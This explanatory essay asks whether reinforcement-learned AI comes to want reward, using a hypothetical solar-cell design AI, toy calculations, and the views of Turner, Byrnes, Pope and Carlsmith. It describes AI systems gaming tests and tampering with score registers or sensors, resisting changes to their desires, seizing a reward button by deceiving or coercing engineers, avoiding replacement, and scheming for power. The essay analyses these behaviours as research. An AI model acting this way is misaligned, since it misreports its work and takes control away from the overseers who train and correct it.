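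Suppose the researchers use the same method to train a network with memory, which receives its past rewards as input, while the levers keep swapping. They then freeze its parameters and swap the levers again. The network chooses the wrong lever perhaps five times, gets no reward, and switches to the other. It has learned to estimate which lever gives reward and to treat a run of failures as evidence of a swap, even though the REINFORCE formula that trained it contains no such estimate.

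This example shows that a model-free method can train a system to follow reward while it runs. The network's input has to include its rewards, or something that reveals them, and the task has to change often enough that following them is worthwhile. An AI that reads its own test log and works on many different design problems could meet both conditions. The example doesn't show that such a system would give up the task for the reward, because in the lever game the task is to find the lever that gives reward.

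The same ambiguity appears in an argument between Gwern and Turner about AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go and chess. The program combines a learned estimate of how good a position is with a search through possible moves. Gwern says the search corrects the estimate, and with enough search the program plays for the true result. Programs that search this way give up territory when they are ahead to make the win safer, because the search counts only wins and losses. Turner replies that the program may be pursuing something that accompanied reward in training, such as winning, rather than the reward signal itself.

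Both descriptions fit AlphaZero's play. But it rates imagined boards by a fixed rule for who has won, and its model of the world includes the board but not the computer it runs on. That makes it closer to what the last section called a task planner than to a reward planner, however thoroughly it searches. Gwern's point does apply to a system whose planning includes the actual source of its reward, because more planning would then move it away from things that used to accompany reward and towards the reward itself.

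### What Turner has revised

Turner now considers reward optimisation more likely than he did in 2022, mainly because of how developers train language models. He had reasoned that reward-seeking would have to start early in reinforcement learning to become the main goal, and that a system at that stage wouldn't know what reward was. People, for example, come to value their friends long before they hear about the brain's reward system. Language models, however, learn from a huge body of text before reinforcement learning begins, so they already have the concept of reward when it starts. Turner accepts that thoughts about reward could therefore be present from the first update, and that training could strengthen them.

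He gives two further reasons. The text contains the stereotype that clever AIs always try to get reward, and a model that identifies as a clever AI may act it out. He also now thinks a language model's priorities are easier to steer than he expected, so a developer who wanted a reward optimiser could probably make one, perhaps just by telling the model to be one.

Turner still predicts that ordinary training will not produce a reward optimiser on its own. He would change his mind if a published result showed a system that prefers getting more reward without doing the task to doing the task for no extra reward, more than 70 percent of the time and in many kinds of task. The system would also have to try to influence the reward signal, and nobody could have trained or told it to maximise reward. A model that writes the expected answers into its code to pass a test doesn't count, because he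 regards this as an unintended solution to the task. This standard excludes a lot of behaviour that could worry an engineer. Højmark and colleagues study reward-seeking, a broader tendency, and found that it can increase during reinforcement learning.

A model's reasoning isn't enough to tell which kind of system it is. Turner notes that a model that writes it should do something "to get higher reward" may want reward, want something that reward would help it get, be imitating text about AIs, or be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well. In *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, one of the researchers says of a version of o3 that reasoned about reward late in its training that, in their personal opinion, "we can't tell what it is".

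### A planner and an editor

Model-based learning needs separate treatment because the programmers build in the planning. In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, Byrnes describes such a system as an agent with desires plus a "little demon" that edits them. The agent, or *planner*, picks the course of action it finds most desirable. The demon, called the *editor* from here on, is a simple learning rule. It compares how desirable the planner found what happened with the reward received, and changes the desires to reduce the difference.

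Suppose the planner tries a new coating that it rates at 10, and the reward is −5. The editor lowers the desirability of whatever the planner is considering at the time. That might be the coating, the supplier, or the idea of trying new things, since the editor has no model of the world and can't tell which one caused the low reward. Over many updates the desires match the reward better, but they can remain inaccurate and even inconsistent with each other.

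The system's desires correspond to its value function, so its planner acts on a learned estimate that changes when a real reward arrives. Its world model may correctly predict that a plan would produce an enormous reward while the value function still rates the plan at zero, much as a person can believe a drug would feel wonderful without being drawn to it.

This makes the planner similar to Dewey's observation-utility maximiser, which judges imagined futures by its own present measure, except that the editor keeps changing the planner's measure. Byrnes says that the planner and editor together form a reward-maximising system, though the planner alone does not try to maximise reward. The description of the combined system helps predict where the planner's desires will drift if the editor has enough time and experience to work with, while the description of the planner alone helps predict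 what the system will do in the near term.

The planner can come to want anything its world model has a concept of, including reward. Byrnes calls this desire a *weak wireheading drive* if the planner wants a higher reward, other things being equal, and a *strong wireheading drive* if it wants nothing else.

He expects a strong drive to be easy to avoid, because the editor only has to attach some value to something other than reward. A weak drive is much harder to rule out, since the AI will sometimes be thinking about reward when reward arrives. A drive counts as weak if the AI also wants many other things, but it can still affect what the AI does. If two plans lead to equally good cells and one also raises the score in the log, a weak drive is enough to make the AI choose that one. It can also outweigh the AI's other desires when the choice barely affects them, or when the reward on offer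 is very large.

### One update in numbers

The editor works from the *reward prediction error*:

error = reward − prediction.

The new value of a plan is its old value plus the learning rate times the error. Suppose the learning rate is 0.5 and a passing cell earns a reward of 1. After enough successes, the AI expects this reward, so the idea "finished, working cell" has a value of 1. Then the AI reads in its documentation that the reward is a number stored in a memory location called the score register. The idea "my score register" starts with a value of 0, and how that value changes depends on what the AI does next.

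| Event | Prediction | Reward | Error | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A good cell passes | 1 | 1 | 0 | No value changes |
| The AI writes 10 to the register | 0 | 10 | 10 | The plan to write to the register rises to 5 |
| The AI writes 10 again | 5 | 10 | 5 | The plan rises to 7.5 |

As long as the AI only makes cells, the idea of the register gains no value, even though the AI knows that a higher number there would mean more reward. The idea of the cell already predicts all the reward, so there is no error to learn from. Byrnes calls this "finders keepers", because the first idea that predicts the reward well keeps the credit. Similarly, a child who has learned to love candy doesn't start craving certain brain signals after hearing that candy causes them.

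Psychologists call the effect *blocking*. In the late 1960s Leon Kamin taught rats that a noise meant a shock was coming, and then added a light to the noise. The rats showed little fear of the light by itself. Rats trained with the noise and light together from the start learned to fear the light, so the earlier training with the noise had blocked learning about the light.

In the second row of the table, a single experience of writing 10 to the register ends the protection by making the plan worth 5, five times as much as a cell. The AI didn't need to want reward beforehand. It could have been exploring, or a software fault could have written the number while the AI had the register in mind.

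If the AI can predict this change, it may refuse to write to the register even once. Suppose it expects to build 20 more good cells, each worth 1 by its present desires. It predicts that after writing to the register once, it will prefer doing that and build no more cells. By its present desires, it would lose 20 and gain nothing. Turner's trash robot is in the same position, and the practical rule he draws from it is to keep the button away from the system until the system can foresee what pressing it would do.

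Jacob Cannell, another commenter on Turner's essay, found this combination of abilities bizarre. He argued that an agent that can predict how a reward will change it can also predict the reward, and that any sensible model-based agent would go and get it unless other considerations weighed against it. Turner replied that people recognised vices as self-reinforcing habits long before anyone knew about reward circuitry. In Byrnes's model, Cannell is right if the system rates plans by adding up the rewards it predicts. But if it rates them with a value function that hasn't been trained on this kind of reward, it can predict the reward and still turn it down.

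Like the grid-world agent that avoided the user, an AI that won't let the register change its desires has a reason to stop the engineers from changing them. Byrnes expects the planner to sabotage the editor as soon as it can, unless it has also come to value the editor's work. Quintin Pope, whose conversations with Turner led to the essay, said the robot would probably want control of the button anyway, to keep anyone from giving it values it doesn't endorse.

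### Where finders keepers runs out

The child learned about candy before learning about brain signals, and the solar-cell AI in the table learned about cells before it learned about its register. A pretrained language model knows about both cells and registers from the start, so blocking gives the cell no advantage.

Suppose the AI predicts reward by adding the value of "good cell" to the value of "high score", and it has both ideas in mind whenever a cell passes. Both values start at 0, and each rises by a quarter of the prediction error. The first reward of 1 raises each value to 0.25. The prediction is then 0.5, so the next error is 0.5 and each value rises to 0.375. Both values approach 0.5, so the AI comes to value a high score without a cell as much as a good cell that nobody records. It has then acquired a weak wireheading drive, even though it has never touched the register.

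Blocking also requires the first idea to predict the reward well. Suppose good cells pass only nine times in ten, because of a bad contact on the test bench, and the AI sees the result on a display just before its reward arrives. "Good cell" starts with a value of 0.9, the average reward, and "passing score on the display" starts at 0. The learning rate is 0.1 for each idea. When a cell passes, both ideas gain a little value. When a good cell fails, there is no passing score, so only "good cell" loses value. After nine passes and one failure, the cell's value has dropped to about 0.85 and the score's has risen to about 0.04. If this continues, the cell's value halves roughly every 140 tests. Eventually the score is worth 1 and the cell nothing, because only the score predicts the reward perfectly.

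Real value functions are more complicated than a sum of two numbers, and an AI might instead learn to want "good cell and working contact". Still, the example shows a mechanism behind Christiano's objection. Every mismatch between task and reward creates an error that moves value towards whatever predicts the reward better. Learning to value the task early slows this shift but may not stop it.

Byrnes names two more influences on what the AI comes to value, and one is timing. If credit goes mainly to what the AI had in mind just before the reward prediction error, the display on the test bench is a good candidate for it, but the reward signal itself arrives too late.

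The other is the system's *priors*, its built-in bias towards giving credit to some kinds of idea over others. Rats easily learn to freeze at a sound that comes before a shock and to feel sick at a taste that comes before vomiting, but they don't easily learn to link a taste with a shock or a sound with vomiting. Byrnes suspects there may be a bias towards simple sensory patterns over abstract concepts, though he says he is still confused about how this works in the brain. An AI with such a bias would attach value to a green light on the bench more readily than to "a cell that will work on a roof for twenty years".

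Timing and priors therefore do little to keep the AI's desire directed at the task. They make the AI less likely to desire the register and more likely to desire the display. This hardly helps the company, because an AI that wants to see a passing score can get one by moving the light sensor.

### The reward button

In *Reward button alignment*, Byrnes considers what would happen if engineers created such a desire on purpose. They would connect the reward to a physical button on a wall, teach the AI to want a person to press it, and then promise to press it in return for work, such as designing a better solar cell. He calls this a terrible plan, but he expects people to be tempted by it and wants to know how far it would get before failing.

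He thinks the engineers could produce the desire fairly easily in a model-based AI that keeps learning while it works. The AI has to experience a few presses, since being told about the button would leave the value function unchanged, as with the register. It has to see the press, perhaps on video, so that a distinctive event comes just before every reward. It should already understand the world well enough to have a concept of someone pressing a button. Other sources of reward, such as a bonus for curiosity, have to be much smaller, unless the engineers switch them off and reset the value function first. The engineers also have to keep their promises, or the AI will not expect work to lead to a press.

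A few presses of the reward button might be enough to make a system want reward if it can already plan, because training then has to instill only the desire, not the skill to act on it. AlphaZero needed millions of games to play Go well, but a person who has eaten one wonderful meal can work out how to get back to the restaurant, including how to book a table and which bus to take when the road is closed.

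The resulting AI would design solar cells only as a means of getting the button pressed. Byrnes thinks it could do a lot of useful work as long as it has no easier way to get the button pressed. Once it can deceive or coerce the engineers or take the button from them, he expects it to do so. He doesn't claim to know exactly what it would want then. It might force people to press the button, persuade them that they want to, build a robot to do it, or make more buttons. Each of these counts as "the button being pressed" in some sense, and the button presses during training don't determine which sense the AI will have learned.

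A commenter pointed out that this account differs from Turner's, in which a robot trained with a button wants the trash put away and leaves the button alone. Byrnes replied that both can be true. Turner was denying that an AI will always want the button pressed, and Byrnes was explaining how to make one that does. They also had different learning methods in mind. In Turner's case, the robot is thinking about the trash when the reward arrives, while in Byrnes's case, the engineers have made sure it is thinking about the button.

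If this is right, the engineers can change what the AI wants by hiding the button. Byrnes describes an arrangement for an AI that writes emails. When it presses "send", the engineers pause it, read the message, decide on a score, and resume the AI with the reward going straight to its learning system. To the AI, the reward comes immediately after sending, and it never sees anyone press a button or frown. For the solar-cell AI, the engineers would pause it when it submits a design, build and test the cell, and resume it with the reward. The AI would then be thinking about the design when the reward arrived.

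Hiding the button removes the most obvious wrong target, but Byrnes doesn't think it solves the problem, because the reward still depends on what the engineers can see, and the AI still has to predict their judgement. Suppose the AI submits a design with a weakness that the test can't detect, and gets the usual reward. If it had the weakness in mind, part of the credit goes to something like "a design that will look good to them". As with penalties for lying, a low score for a weakness the engineers catch may teach the AI only to avoid detectable ones. He therefore expects the AI to end up wanting to *seem* to complete the task.

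### From the button to the wire

An AI that wants its reward button pressed doesn't yet want reward itself. Byrnes compares it to a hungry person, who wants food rather than the reward that eating produces in the brain. But pressing the button only closes a circuit, which sends a current along a wire to set the score register. A cleverer AI might see that these later steps are what matter.

A commenter made this case under another of Byrnes's essays, *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*. The commenter argued that a very simple agent would be happy with videos of the button being pressed, a cleverer one would care about the real button, and one slightly cleverer than that would realise that a wire runs from the button to its own reward circuit. Stopping at the right level of reality looked "awfully delicate". The commenter thought that people mostly do stop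 there because evolution did part of the learning for them in advance, and that an AI relying only on its own reward would lack that help.

Byrnes agreed about the videos but not about the wire. An AI that keeps learning would watch a video, get no reward and lose interest. But it has never tried short-circuiting the wire, so it would judge that plan by its current desires, which are for the button. Opening the wall and joining the wires would ruin the thing it values most and make it stop caring about the button. The AI could reject the plan even if it knew all about wiring, because wanting the button isn't a mistaken belief that more knowledge would correct. In Byrnes's imagined case, it even keeps a drawer of similar buttons for its own projects. If the AI did short-circuit the wire once, though, the reward would change its desires and it would want to do it again.

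Byrnes seems right that a better world model doesn't by itself change the value function, as long as the two are separate parts and only actual rewards change the value function. The commenter's worry is harder to dismiss while the desire is forming. An AI that already knows about wiring could be thinking of "current in the wire" when the button is first pressed, and that idea predicts the reward just as well as the button does. Byrnes would expect most of the credit to go to the visible event just before the reward, but the earlier calculation with two ideas gives no reason to expect all of it to go there.

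If the wire comes loose, no reward follows when an engineer presses the button. The AI had valued the press at 1, so the error is −1, and at a learning rate of 0.5 the value drops to 0.5. After the repair, "a press with the wire connected" predicts the reward better than "a press" does. The AI learns that the connection matters by the same process that taught it to ignore videos. Each such fault can move the AI's desire one link along the chain toward the register, even if the AI gets no smarter. Byrnes expects an AI that starts out wanting red buttons in general to find the other buttons disappointing and settle on the one that works.

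So how far the AI's desire shifts toward reward depends on what it has experienced as well as on how clever it is. If a company keeps its equipment reliable and keeps the AI away from the wire that carries the reward signal, the learning process has few errors to correct. The company has to do this for as long as the AI is learning, because a single short circuit while the AI is thinking about the wire could be enough to shift the desire.

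## What human drives do and do not show

Humans have a built-in reward system and have used their intelligence to change their surroundings so that they can satisfy their drives without doing what the drives are for. Artificial sweeteners taste sweet but supply almost no energy. Contraception separates sex from reproduction, pornography arouses people who have no partner with them, and heroin produces pleasure without any useful activity. Writers on AI often cite these examples as evidence of what a capable AI would do about its own reward.

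People have *innate drives*, built-in tendencies to find some things rewarding, such as sweet tastes, and others unpleasant, such as injury. A drive's *function* is the effect that helped it spread among our ancestors. The function of a sweet tooth was to get people to eat energy-rich food. The drive itself responds to a *trigger*, in this case a sweet taste, which usually came with that effect in the past. General intelligence lets people make and use technology that supplies the trigger without the effect. In the same way, engineers reward an AI for a test result that usually comes with a good solar cell, and a clever enough AI finds a way to get the result without making a good cell.

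The inventions differ in how much they skip:

| Invention | What the person gets | What the person misses | Nearest case for the solar-cell AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweetener | A sweet taste | Energy | A high simulator score for a cell that nobody could build |
| Pornography | The sight of a partner | The partner | A high reading from a light sensor that the AI has moved |
| Electrode in the brain | The reward signal | Any trigger at all | A high number that the AI writes to its own score register |

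Someone who drinks diet cola still wants a sweet drink and gets one. Only the electrode in the table resembles wireheading, though drugs like heroin come close because they act on the brain without going through the senses.

### Gull chicks, rats and a few patients

The biologist Niko Tinbergen found that an artificial trigger can work better than the natural one. Herring gull chicks beg for food by pecking at a red spot on the parent's bill. Around 1950, Tinbergen and his colleagues held model heads and bills in front of young chicks, varied the features and counted the pecks. A thin red rod with white bands drew more pecks than a realistic model of a gull's head. Biologists call such a trigger a *supernormal stimulus*. The chicks did not make the rod, so the experiment shows only that something can trigger a behavior without serving that behavior's function. A more intelligent animal can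 seek out such triggers or build them.

Animals can also skip the trigger, as James Olds and Peter Milner reported in 1954. They implanted electrodes in rats' brains and put each rat in a box with a lever that switched on a weak current. When the electrode was in certain places, especially the septal area in the forebrain, the rats pressed the lever repeatedly. One pressed it more than 7,500 times in 12 hours. When the experimenters turned off the current, the rats soon stopped. Electrodes in some other parts of the brain had no such effect, so the location of the stimulation mattered.

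Rats starved themselves in later experiments, where they had only a short time each day to press for either food or stimulation, though retellings often say the earlier rats pressed until they died. None of the rats knew what an electrode was. A rat had no interest in the lever until a press delivered the current, and then it wanted to press again. The AI that wrote to its score register once was in the same position.

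Doctors have described very few human cases. In an essay on brain stimulation as a danger to civilisation, Alexey Turchin and a coauthor quote a 1986 report by Portenoy and colleagues about a woman with chronic pain. Surgeons had implanted electrodes deep in her brain to relieve the pain, and one electrode also produced erotic sensations. She came to use the stimulator all day at times, neglecting her family and hygiene. She developed a sore on the finger that turned the dial and often tampered with the device to make the current stronger. In 1972 the psychiatrist Robert Heath described a man who had stimulated his own brain by pressing a button more than a thousand times in a three-hour session and protested when the researchers disconnected him.

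These patients were seriously ill, and doctors wrote about them because they were unusual, so their cases can't show how most people would react. Turchin also cites an article reporting that depressed people who could stimulate themselves with an electrode did so only while depressed, which would suggest that access doesn't always lead to compulsion.

The neuroscientists Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson argue that when an animal presses a lever for electrical brain stimulation, it shows that it *wants* the stimulation, which is different from *liking* it. They judge liking by facial expressions, since rats, like babies, lick their lips at sugar and gape at bitter tastes. When researchers removed nearly all the dopamine from the relevant parts of rats' brains, the rats stopped feeding themselves and would have starved without help, but they still licked their lips when someone put sugar in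 their mouths. Rats will also press a lever to stimulate a particular brain area, and Berridge found that stimulating it made them eat more without showing more enjoyment of the food.

The woman with the stimulator seems to fit this pattern. The current aroused her but didn't bring orgasm, and in later years heavy use came with attacks of anxiety, yet she kept turning the dial. If Berridge and Robinson are right, the common explanation that addicts seek pleasure is at best incomplete, and the comparison with an AI doesn't depend on whether the AI can enjoy anything.

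### Evolution as trainer, or the brain as trainer

Writers draw two different analogies from these facts and often run them together.

In the *evolution analogy*, evolution is the trainer and a person is the trained system. The score is *inclusive genetic fitness*, which is roughly a person's success in passing on genes, including through relatives. *The curious case of Pretty Good human inner/outer alignment* gives a typical version, in which feeling good went together with spreading one's genes until people worked out how to have protected sex or watch virtual-reality pornography. The essay presents this account as incomplete.

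In the *lifetime analogy*, the brain's reward system is the trainer, its reward signal is the score, and a person's learned desires are the result. In *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like [model-based RL] AGI*, Byrnes attributes an adult's likes and dislikes to a lifetime of updates, which trace back to reward calculations in and around the hypothalamus and brainstem.

Contraception means opposite things in the two analogies. A couple using it resemble an AI that knows how to score higher but doesn't try to, if the score is fitness. But if the score is the brain's reward, they are like an AI that collects its reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage.

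The predictions for the solar-cell AI also differ. By analogy with evolution, years of training on efficient cells could leave the AI wanting something that used to accompany efficiency, such as a textured surface. It would keep texturing surfaces even after learning that the engineers now score them lower. But it would not want the score for its own sake, just as people don't want genetic fitness for its own sake. In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, a review of the debate about evolution and AI, Byrnes points out that if people did, they would offer their life savings for the chance to donate sperm.

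If the lifetime analogy holds, the AI would come to want a passing result on the bench and look for easier ways to get one. If it ever wrote to the register, it might keep doing so, as a rat keeps pressing a lever that gives it a reward.

The evolution analogy is a reason to worry that an AI will have the wrong goal, but if anything, it is evidence against reward-seeking. That evidence is weak for language models, because they start out with a concept of reward, whereas our ancestors had no concept of fitness while their drives were evolving.

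### How closely the trainer watches

Quintin Pope thinks the lifetime analogy is much more useful than the evolutionary one. The podcast AXRP (2023) introduced him as a leading researcher behind *shard theory*, an approach to AI alignment that emphasises the similarities between AI training and human learning within a lifetime. Pope (2022) argued in *Evolution is a bad analogy for AGI* that the gap between human values and genetic fitness is little evidence of how far an AI's values will stray from its training.

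Pope gave his main reason in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023). The "sharp left turn" is a feared moment when an AI's abilities suddenly outgrow the methods that keep its goals in line. He argues that evolution works on two levels. Genes set up the brain and its drives, the brain then learns on its own for a lifetime, and natural selection changes the genes only slightly before the next generation starts. He calculates that even at a conservative two updates per second, a brain makes about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation, none of which natural selection corrects during that time. AI developers, by contrast, choose the training data and adjust the system throughout training.

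Pope also rejects the usual claim that evolution trained people in one environment and that they now live in another. A child who grows up with soft drinks learns to like them from her own rewards. She and a child of 100,000 years ago come from two separate training runs on different data. Suppose the company trains one AI on an accurate test bench and another on a faulty one, and the second AI learns to exploit the fault. This would show that training on a faulty bench can teach an AI to exploit it, but not that an AI trained on an accurate bench would start to misbehave when moved to a faulty one.

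Pope says that to repeat what happened with evolution, a developer would have to build an inner learner whose own training objective doesn't mention human values, give it billions of times more optimisation than the process that designed it, and leave it entirely unsupervised. He compares this to a car maker using landmines as hubcaps, where the resulting explosions would be no evidence about other makers' cars.

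The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues in his *Response to Quintin Pope’s Evolution Provides No Evidence For the Sharp Left Turn* that these conditions are too strict. He thinks the inner learner has to be better than the outer process at the things that matter, but that the factor of billions is arbitrary. He also says that if abilities had grown gradually over millions of years and people had consciously pursued genetic fitness, everyone would have found it reassuring, so the opposite outcome has to count as some evidence for concern.

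Pope replied that if the peculiar structure of evolution was almost certain to produce the human outcome anyway, that outcome was just as likely without any general tendency for learners to break away from their training. Observing it therefore shouldn't change anyone's belief in such a tendency. He made this argument about the sudden growth of human abilities, but it also applies to the gap between human desires and fitness.

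The disagreement is smaller than it sounds. Suppose the gap was certain to arise if the general tendency exists and had an 80 percent chance of arising if it doesn't. Someone who initially gave the tendency a 50 percent chance of existing should move to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8), or about 56 percent. The gap is therefore evidence, as Mowshowitz says, but not much. A big change would require believing that natural selection, acting once a generation on creatures with no idea of fitness, would normally have produced people who pursue fitness, which is hard to believe.

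### The absent designer

Byrnes accepts that evolution is a poor analogy, and *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* replaces it with a story. A demigod named Ev designs human beings 100,000 years ago and wants each of them to have high genetic fitness. She gives them a powerful learning algorithm and sensible drives, such as an aversion to injury and a liking for sugar that depends on hunger. She tests her design on groups of people in Africa, adjusts it until they behave as she intended, and leaves. When she returns in 2025, she finds ice cream, social media and fentanyl. Some people explore video-game worlds without leaving the house, and others care intensely about the position of Jupiter.

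Ev stands for the programmers, and learning within a lifetime stands for AI training. The story keeps the comparison that Pope considers informative and adds someone who writes the reward function. It also weakens his point about separate training runs. Byrnes has in mind an AI that keeps learning while it works and can come up with new ideas and technology. Such an AI would change its own circumstances, and its desires would keep changing as a result. It could end up in situations its designers never tested, even if no one moved it to a new environment.

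Pope had already objected in his reply to Mowshowitz that putting programmers in evolution's place doesn't rescue the analogy, because programmers choose training methods for reasons very different from what shaped the brain. Ev's case avoids part of this objection because she chooses drives for good reasons and is still surprised by the result. But the surprise also depends on her staying away. Byrnes doesn't think that testing before release could give much confidence about an AI that keeps learning, but he says that supervising it as it works "really changes the mental image". He considers it an open question whether people can keep up such supervision.

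*A Lens on the Sharp Left Turn* uses *slack* to mean how much room a learning process has before something corrects it. Ev leaves her people enormous slack, while Pope thinks that AI training leaves little. The solar-cell AI could have a lot or a little. If it submits one design, waits for the engineers to build and test the cell, and learns only from their result, an odd desire has little chance to grow unseen. The AI has far more slack if it runs the laboratory for six months and learns from 1,000 automated tests a day while an engineer examines one a day, because people will have checked only about 180 of its roughly 180,000 rewards.

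A narrow task probably helps here because engineers can check the result, such as a solar cell's efficiency, independently. The decisions of an AI that runs a company are much harder to check. A company loses some of this advantage if it asks for a narrow product but lets the AI choose its own tests and methods.

### Why most people don't wirehead

Few people seem to want an electrode in their brain, though most would if intelligence and a reward system were enough to produce a desire for direct reward. Practical obstacles account for some of this reluctance, since deep brain stimulation is major surgery and costs $30,000 to $50,000 by Turchin's estimate. But heroin and cocaine require no surgery, and most people who could get them still don't take them.

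One reason is that people can foresee what a drug would do to their desires. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, Byrnes says he has always avoided cigarettes because he doesn't want to get addicted. He calls this *deliberate incomplete exploration*, which means avoiding a situation because its rewards would change what one wants. An AI that refuses to write to its score register even once is doing the same.

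Many people know that smoking is rewarding and still avoid it, which is fairly good evidence that a clever agent can understand a source of reward without wanting it. The evidence would be stronger if non-smokers had no other reasons to abstain, but they also fear cancer and their friends' disapproval. This kind of avoidance can also be unwelcome in an AI. For example, an AI that wants textured surfaces could protect that desire by avoiding the tests that would have corrected it.

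People also have many drives that conflict with each other. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes proposes that two of them strongly influence how people treat each other. *Sympathy Reward* makes it pleasant to think that a friend is happy, and *Approval Reward* makes it pleasant to think that a friend thinks well of you. He believes that sympathy alone would favour strapping everyone to a table with a heroin drip. Approval counters this by leading people to take pride in their character, follow social norms and respect what others want for themselves. The underlying brain circuits are his own hypothesis, but the conflict between drives is familiar. For example, someone tempted by heroin may think of what their family would say.

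An AI rewarded only for measured efficiency has no second drive to deter it from moving the light sensor. It could still learn several desires from that one reward, such as a desire for accurate records or a well-run test, and these might deter it. But it would have learned them all from the same number, so a way of raising that number directly could weaken them all together.

People even weaken their own drives on purpose. Byrnes mentions Ozempic, which people take because they don't like how hungry they get. A person who wanted as much reward as possible would have little reason to make food less tempting, unless the resulting health or compliments were more rewarding than the food. Most people seem to reason about their health and looks rather than their total reward.

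Once someone has tried getting reward directly, the desire for more may outweigh their other desires. The woman with the stimulator begged her family to limit her access to it, and each time she soon demanded it back. She apparently still wanted her old life, but she often wanted the current more.

Something most individuals refuse can also spread through a society. Byrnes thinks that with enough time and technology, culture often drifts towards things that stimulate people's drives more strongly and directly. Only a few people have to invent such a thing before others can copy, sell or try it. AI systems that share their learning could spread a discovery much faster. Suppose the company runs 1,000 copies of its AI and trains them all on pooled experience, and each copy has a 1 in 10,000 chance per day of writing to the score register by accident. On average, one of them will do so every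 ten days, and the update will reach all the others.

### New means and the desire for reward

Nearly all the human inventions are new ways to get things people already wanted. Someone who orders a diet cola wants sweetness. If a waiter offered her the brain signal without the drink, she would probably be baffled, and liking cola would not make her accept. The rats and the patients did come to want direct stimulation, but only after they had received it.

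A few people seem to want wireheading on reflection, without having tried it. Turchin relates that the Dalai Lama once said he would volunteer as the first patient for a risk-free electrode that removed negative emotions, as long as it left his intelligence and critical mind intact. Some utilitarian philosophers have also defended wireheading. People can therefore arrive at this desire by thinking about it, which is a reason not to assume that an AI never could. But the Dalai Lama wanted relief from negative emotions, and only if he kept his judgement, which is very different from wanting reward above everything else.

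This makes the solar-cell AI more likely to target the faulty simulator and the light sensor than the register. Human cases don't rule out an interest in the register, but it would more likely start by accident, as a similar interest did for a woman whose surgeons were trying to treat her pain.

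## Why training on many tasks may favour attention to the grader

An AI that writes to its own score register probably found the register by chance. Attention to the grader could arise in a more ordinary way, as a model learns to do well on many different tasks. Developers train language models on thousands of bounded problems, such as repairing a program, proving a theorem or choosing the layers of a solar cell. The problems have different goals, but each has a grader, so a model that works out what the grader will reward can use the same approach on all of them.

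### One question for every task

Suppose the company trains its AI on 1,000 kinds of design problem and gives it 20 attempts at each. A habit that helps only with solar cells, such as texturing the surface, can earn reward in at most 20 attempts. Asking what the grader will score can help in all 20,000, so training has a thousand times as many opportunities to strengthen that habit.

Asking "what do the engineers want?" is just as general, though. The two questions lead to different designs only when the grader and the engineers' intention differ. Suppose this happens in 5 percent of attempts, and both approaches average 0.8 in the other 95 percent. In that 5 percent, following the intention averages 0.3 and following the grader averages 0.9. The overall averages are then 0.775 for following the intention and 0.805 for following the grader.

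An advantage of 0.03 would be hard to notice in any one task, but it recurs throughout training and can add up. If each update multiplied the odds of following the grader by 1.003, odds of 1 to 999 would become even after about 2,300 updates. Real training doesn't just shift the odds between two complete policies, and other pressures can outweigh a small advantage.

Højmark and colleagues expect reinforcement learning to be the main cause of reward-seeking, because tracking the grader earns a high score under almost any reward function. They also doubt that more varied training would fix it. In the game where the agent learned to run right, if the trainers had moved the coin, the agent would have lost points until it learned to look for it. A model that correctly anticipates its grader wouldn't lose points however the tasks varied, because the grader determines the score.

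### Playing the training game

*Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) gave an early, detailed account of the motives that could produce this behaviour. Carlsmith calls a model a *training-gamer* if it understands how its developers train it and aims for reward on the current *episode*, the period over which training pushes it to do well. The phrase "training game" comes from a 2022 essay by Ajeya Cotra.

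Carlsmith divides training-gamers into terminal and instrumental ones, a distinction that Højmark and colleagues later applied to reward-seeking. An instrumental training-gamer could in principle have any goal, such as getting the laboratory's staff a raise, but Carlsmith is mainly concerned with those that aim to gain power later for themselves or other AIs, which he calls *schemers*.

A model can also score well without playing the training game. It may want exactly what training rewards, in which case Carlsmith calls it a "training saint". Or it may want something else that has so far led to the same reward, as the agent that ran right did.

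Carlsmith accepts Turner's point that reward need not become a model's goal, but he thinks goals close to reward deserve special attention. A model driven by curiosity will score badly when its developers put it in a situation where curiosity isn't rewarded, and training will then weaken the curiosity. A model that wants reward will do well there too. Training can therefore remove many of the goals that compete with reward-seeking, but not a wish to do exactly what the grader rewards.

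He put the probability of scheming at about 25 percent for a goal-directed model that is somewhat more capable than humans, understands its situation and was trained by ordinary methods. One reason is that only a few specific goals would make a model want reward or the task for its own sake, while a great many long-term goals could give it a reason to earn reward now and gain power later. But he is wary of turning that count into a probability, because selection can quickly overcome a difference in numbers. Suppose, as an invented example, that there were 2¹⁰⁰ scheming goals for every other suitable goal, and that each training step could halve the number of candidates. Then 100 additional steps would be enough to cancel the ratio, if something in training favoured models that don't scheme.

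### Which motives survive selection

Carlsmith compared types of model, but in 2025 Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, proposed starting from the selection process and working out what would survive it. They called this the *behavioral selection model*. A follow-up essay, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, explains how it works. The unit of selection is a *cognitive pattern*, meaning any part of the AI's thinking that influences its actions, whether a small habit or an overall goal.

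The analysis begins with a diagram of what a pattern's actions cause. For the solar-cell AI, the pattern leads to a design, and the design's score determines whether training strengthens the pattern. If the pattern is still there when the company puts the AI to work, it has influence in *deployment*, which may bring it resources or power. The next step is to consider how much each pattern's actions during training raise the chance that the pattern itself will have influence in deployment. The model's hypothesis is that the patterns whose actions raise this chance most are the most likely to drive the finished AI.

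Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* calls such patterns *fit* and describes several kinds. A *fitness-seeker* wants to be selected, or wants something that leads almost directly to selection, such as reward. A schemer wants something that selection would help it get. A *kludge* is a collection of narrower motives that together happen to produce behaviour that scores well. The table applies these ideas to the solar-cell AI and lists reward-seekers and influence-seekers as two kinds of fitness-seeker.

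| Motive | What the AI wants | Why it scores well in training | What it may do at work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kludge | Textured surfaces, tidy reports, pleased reviewers | These things usually earn points | Keep producing them, even where they don't help |
| Reward-seeker | A high score for the current design | The score is its goal | Find new ways to get the score |
| Influence-seeker | To be the version the company uses | High scores help to get it chosen | Avoid anything that would get it replaced |
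| Schemer | Power for a distant goal of its own | Being chosen brings it closer to power | Take power once the engineers can't stop it |

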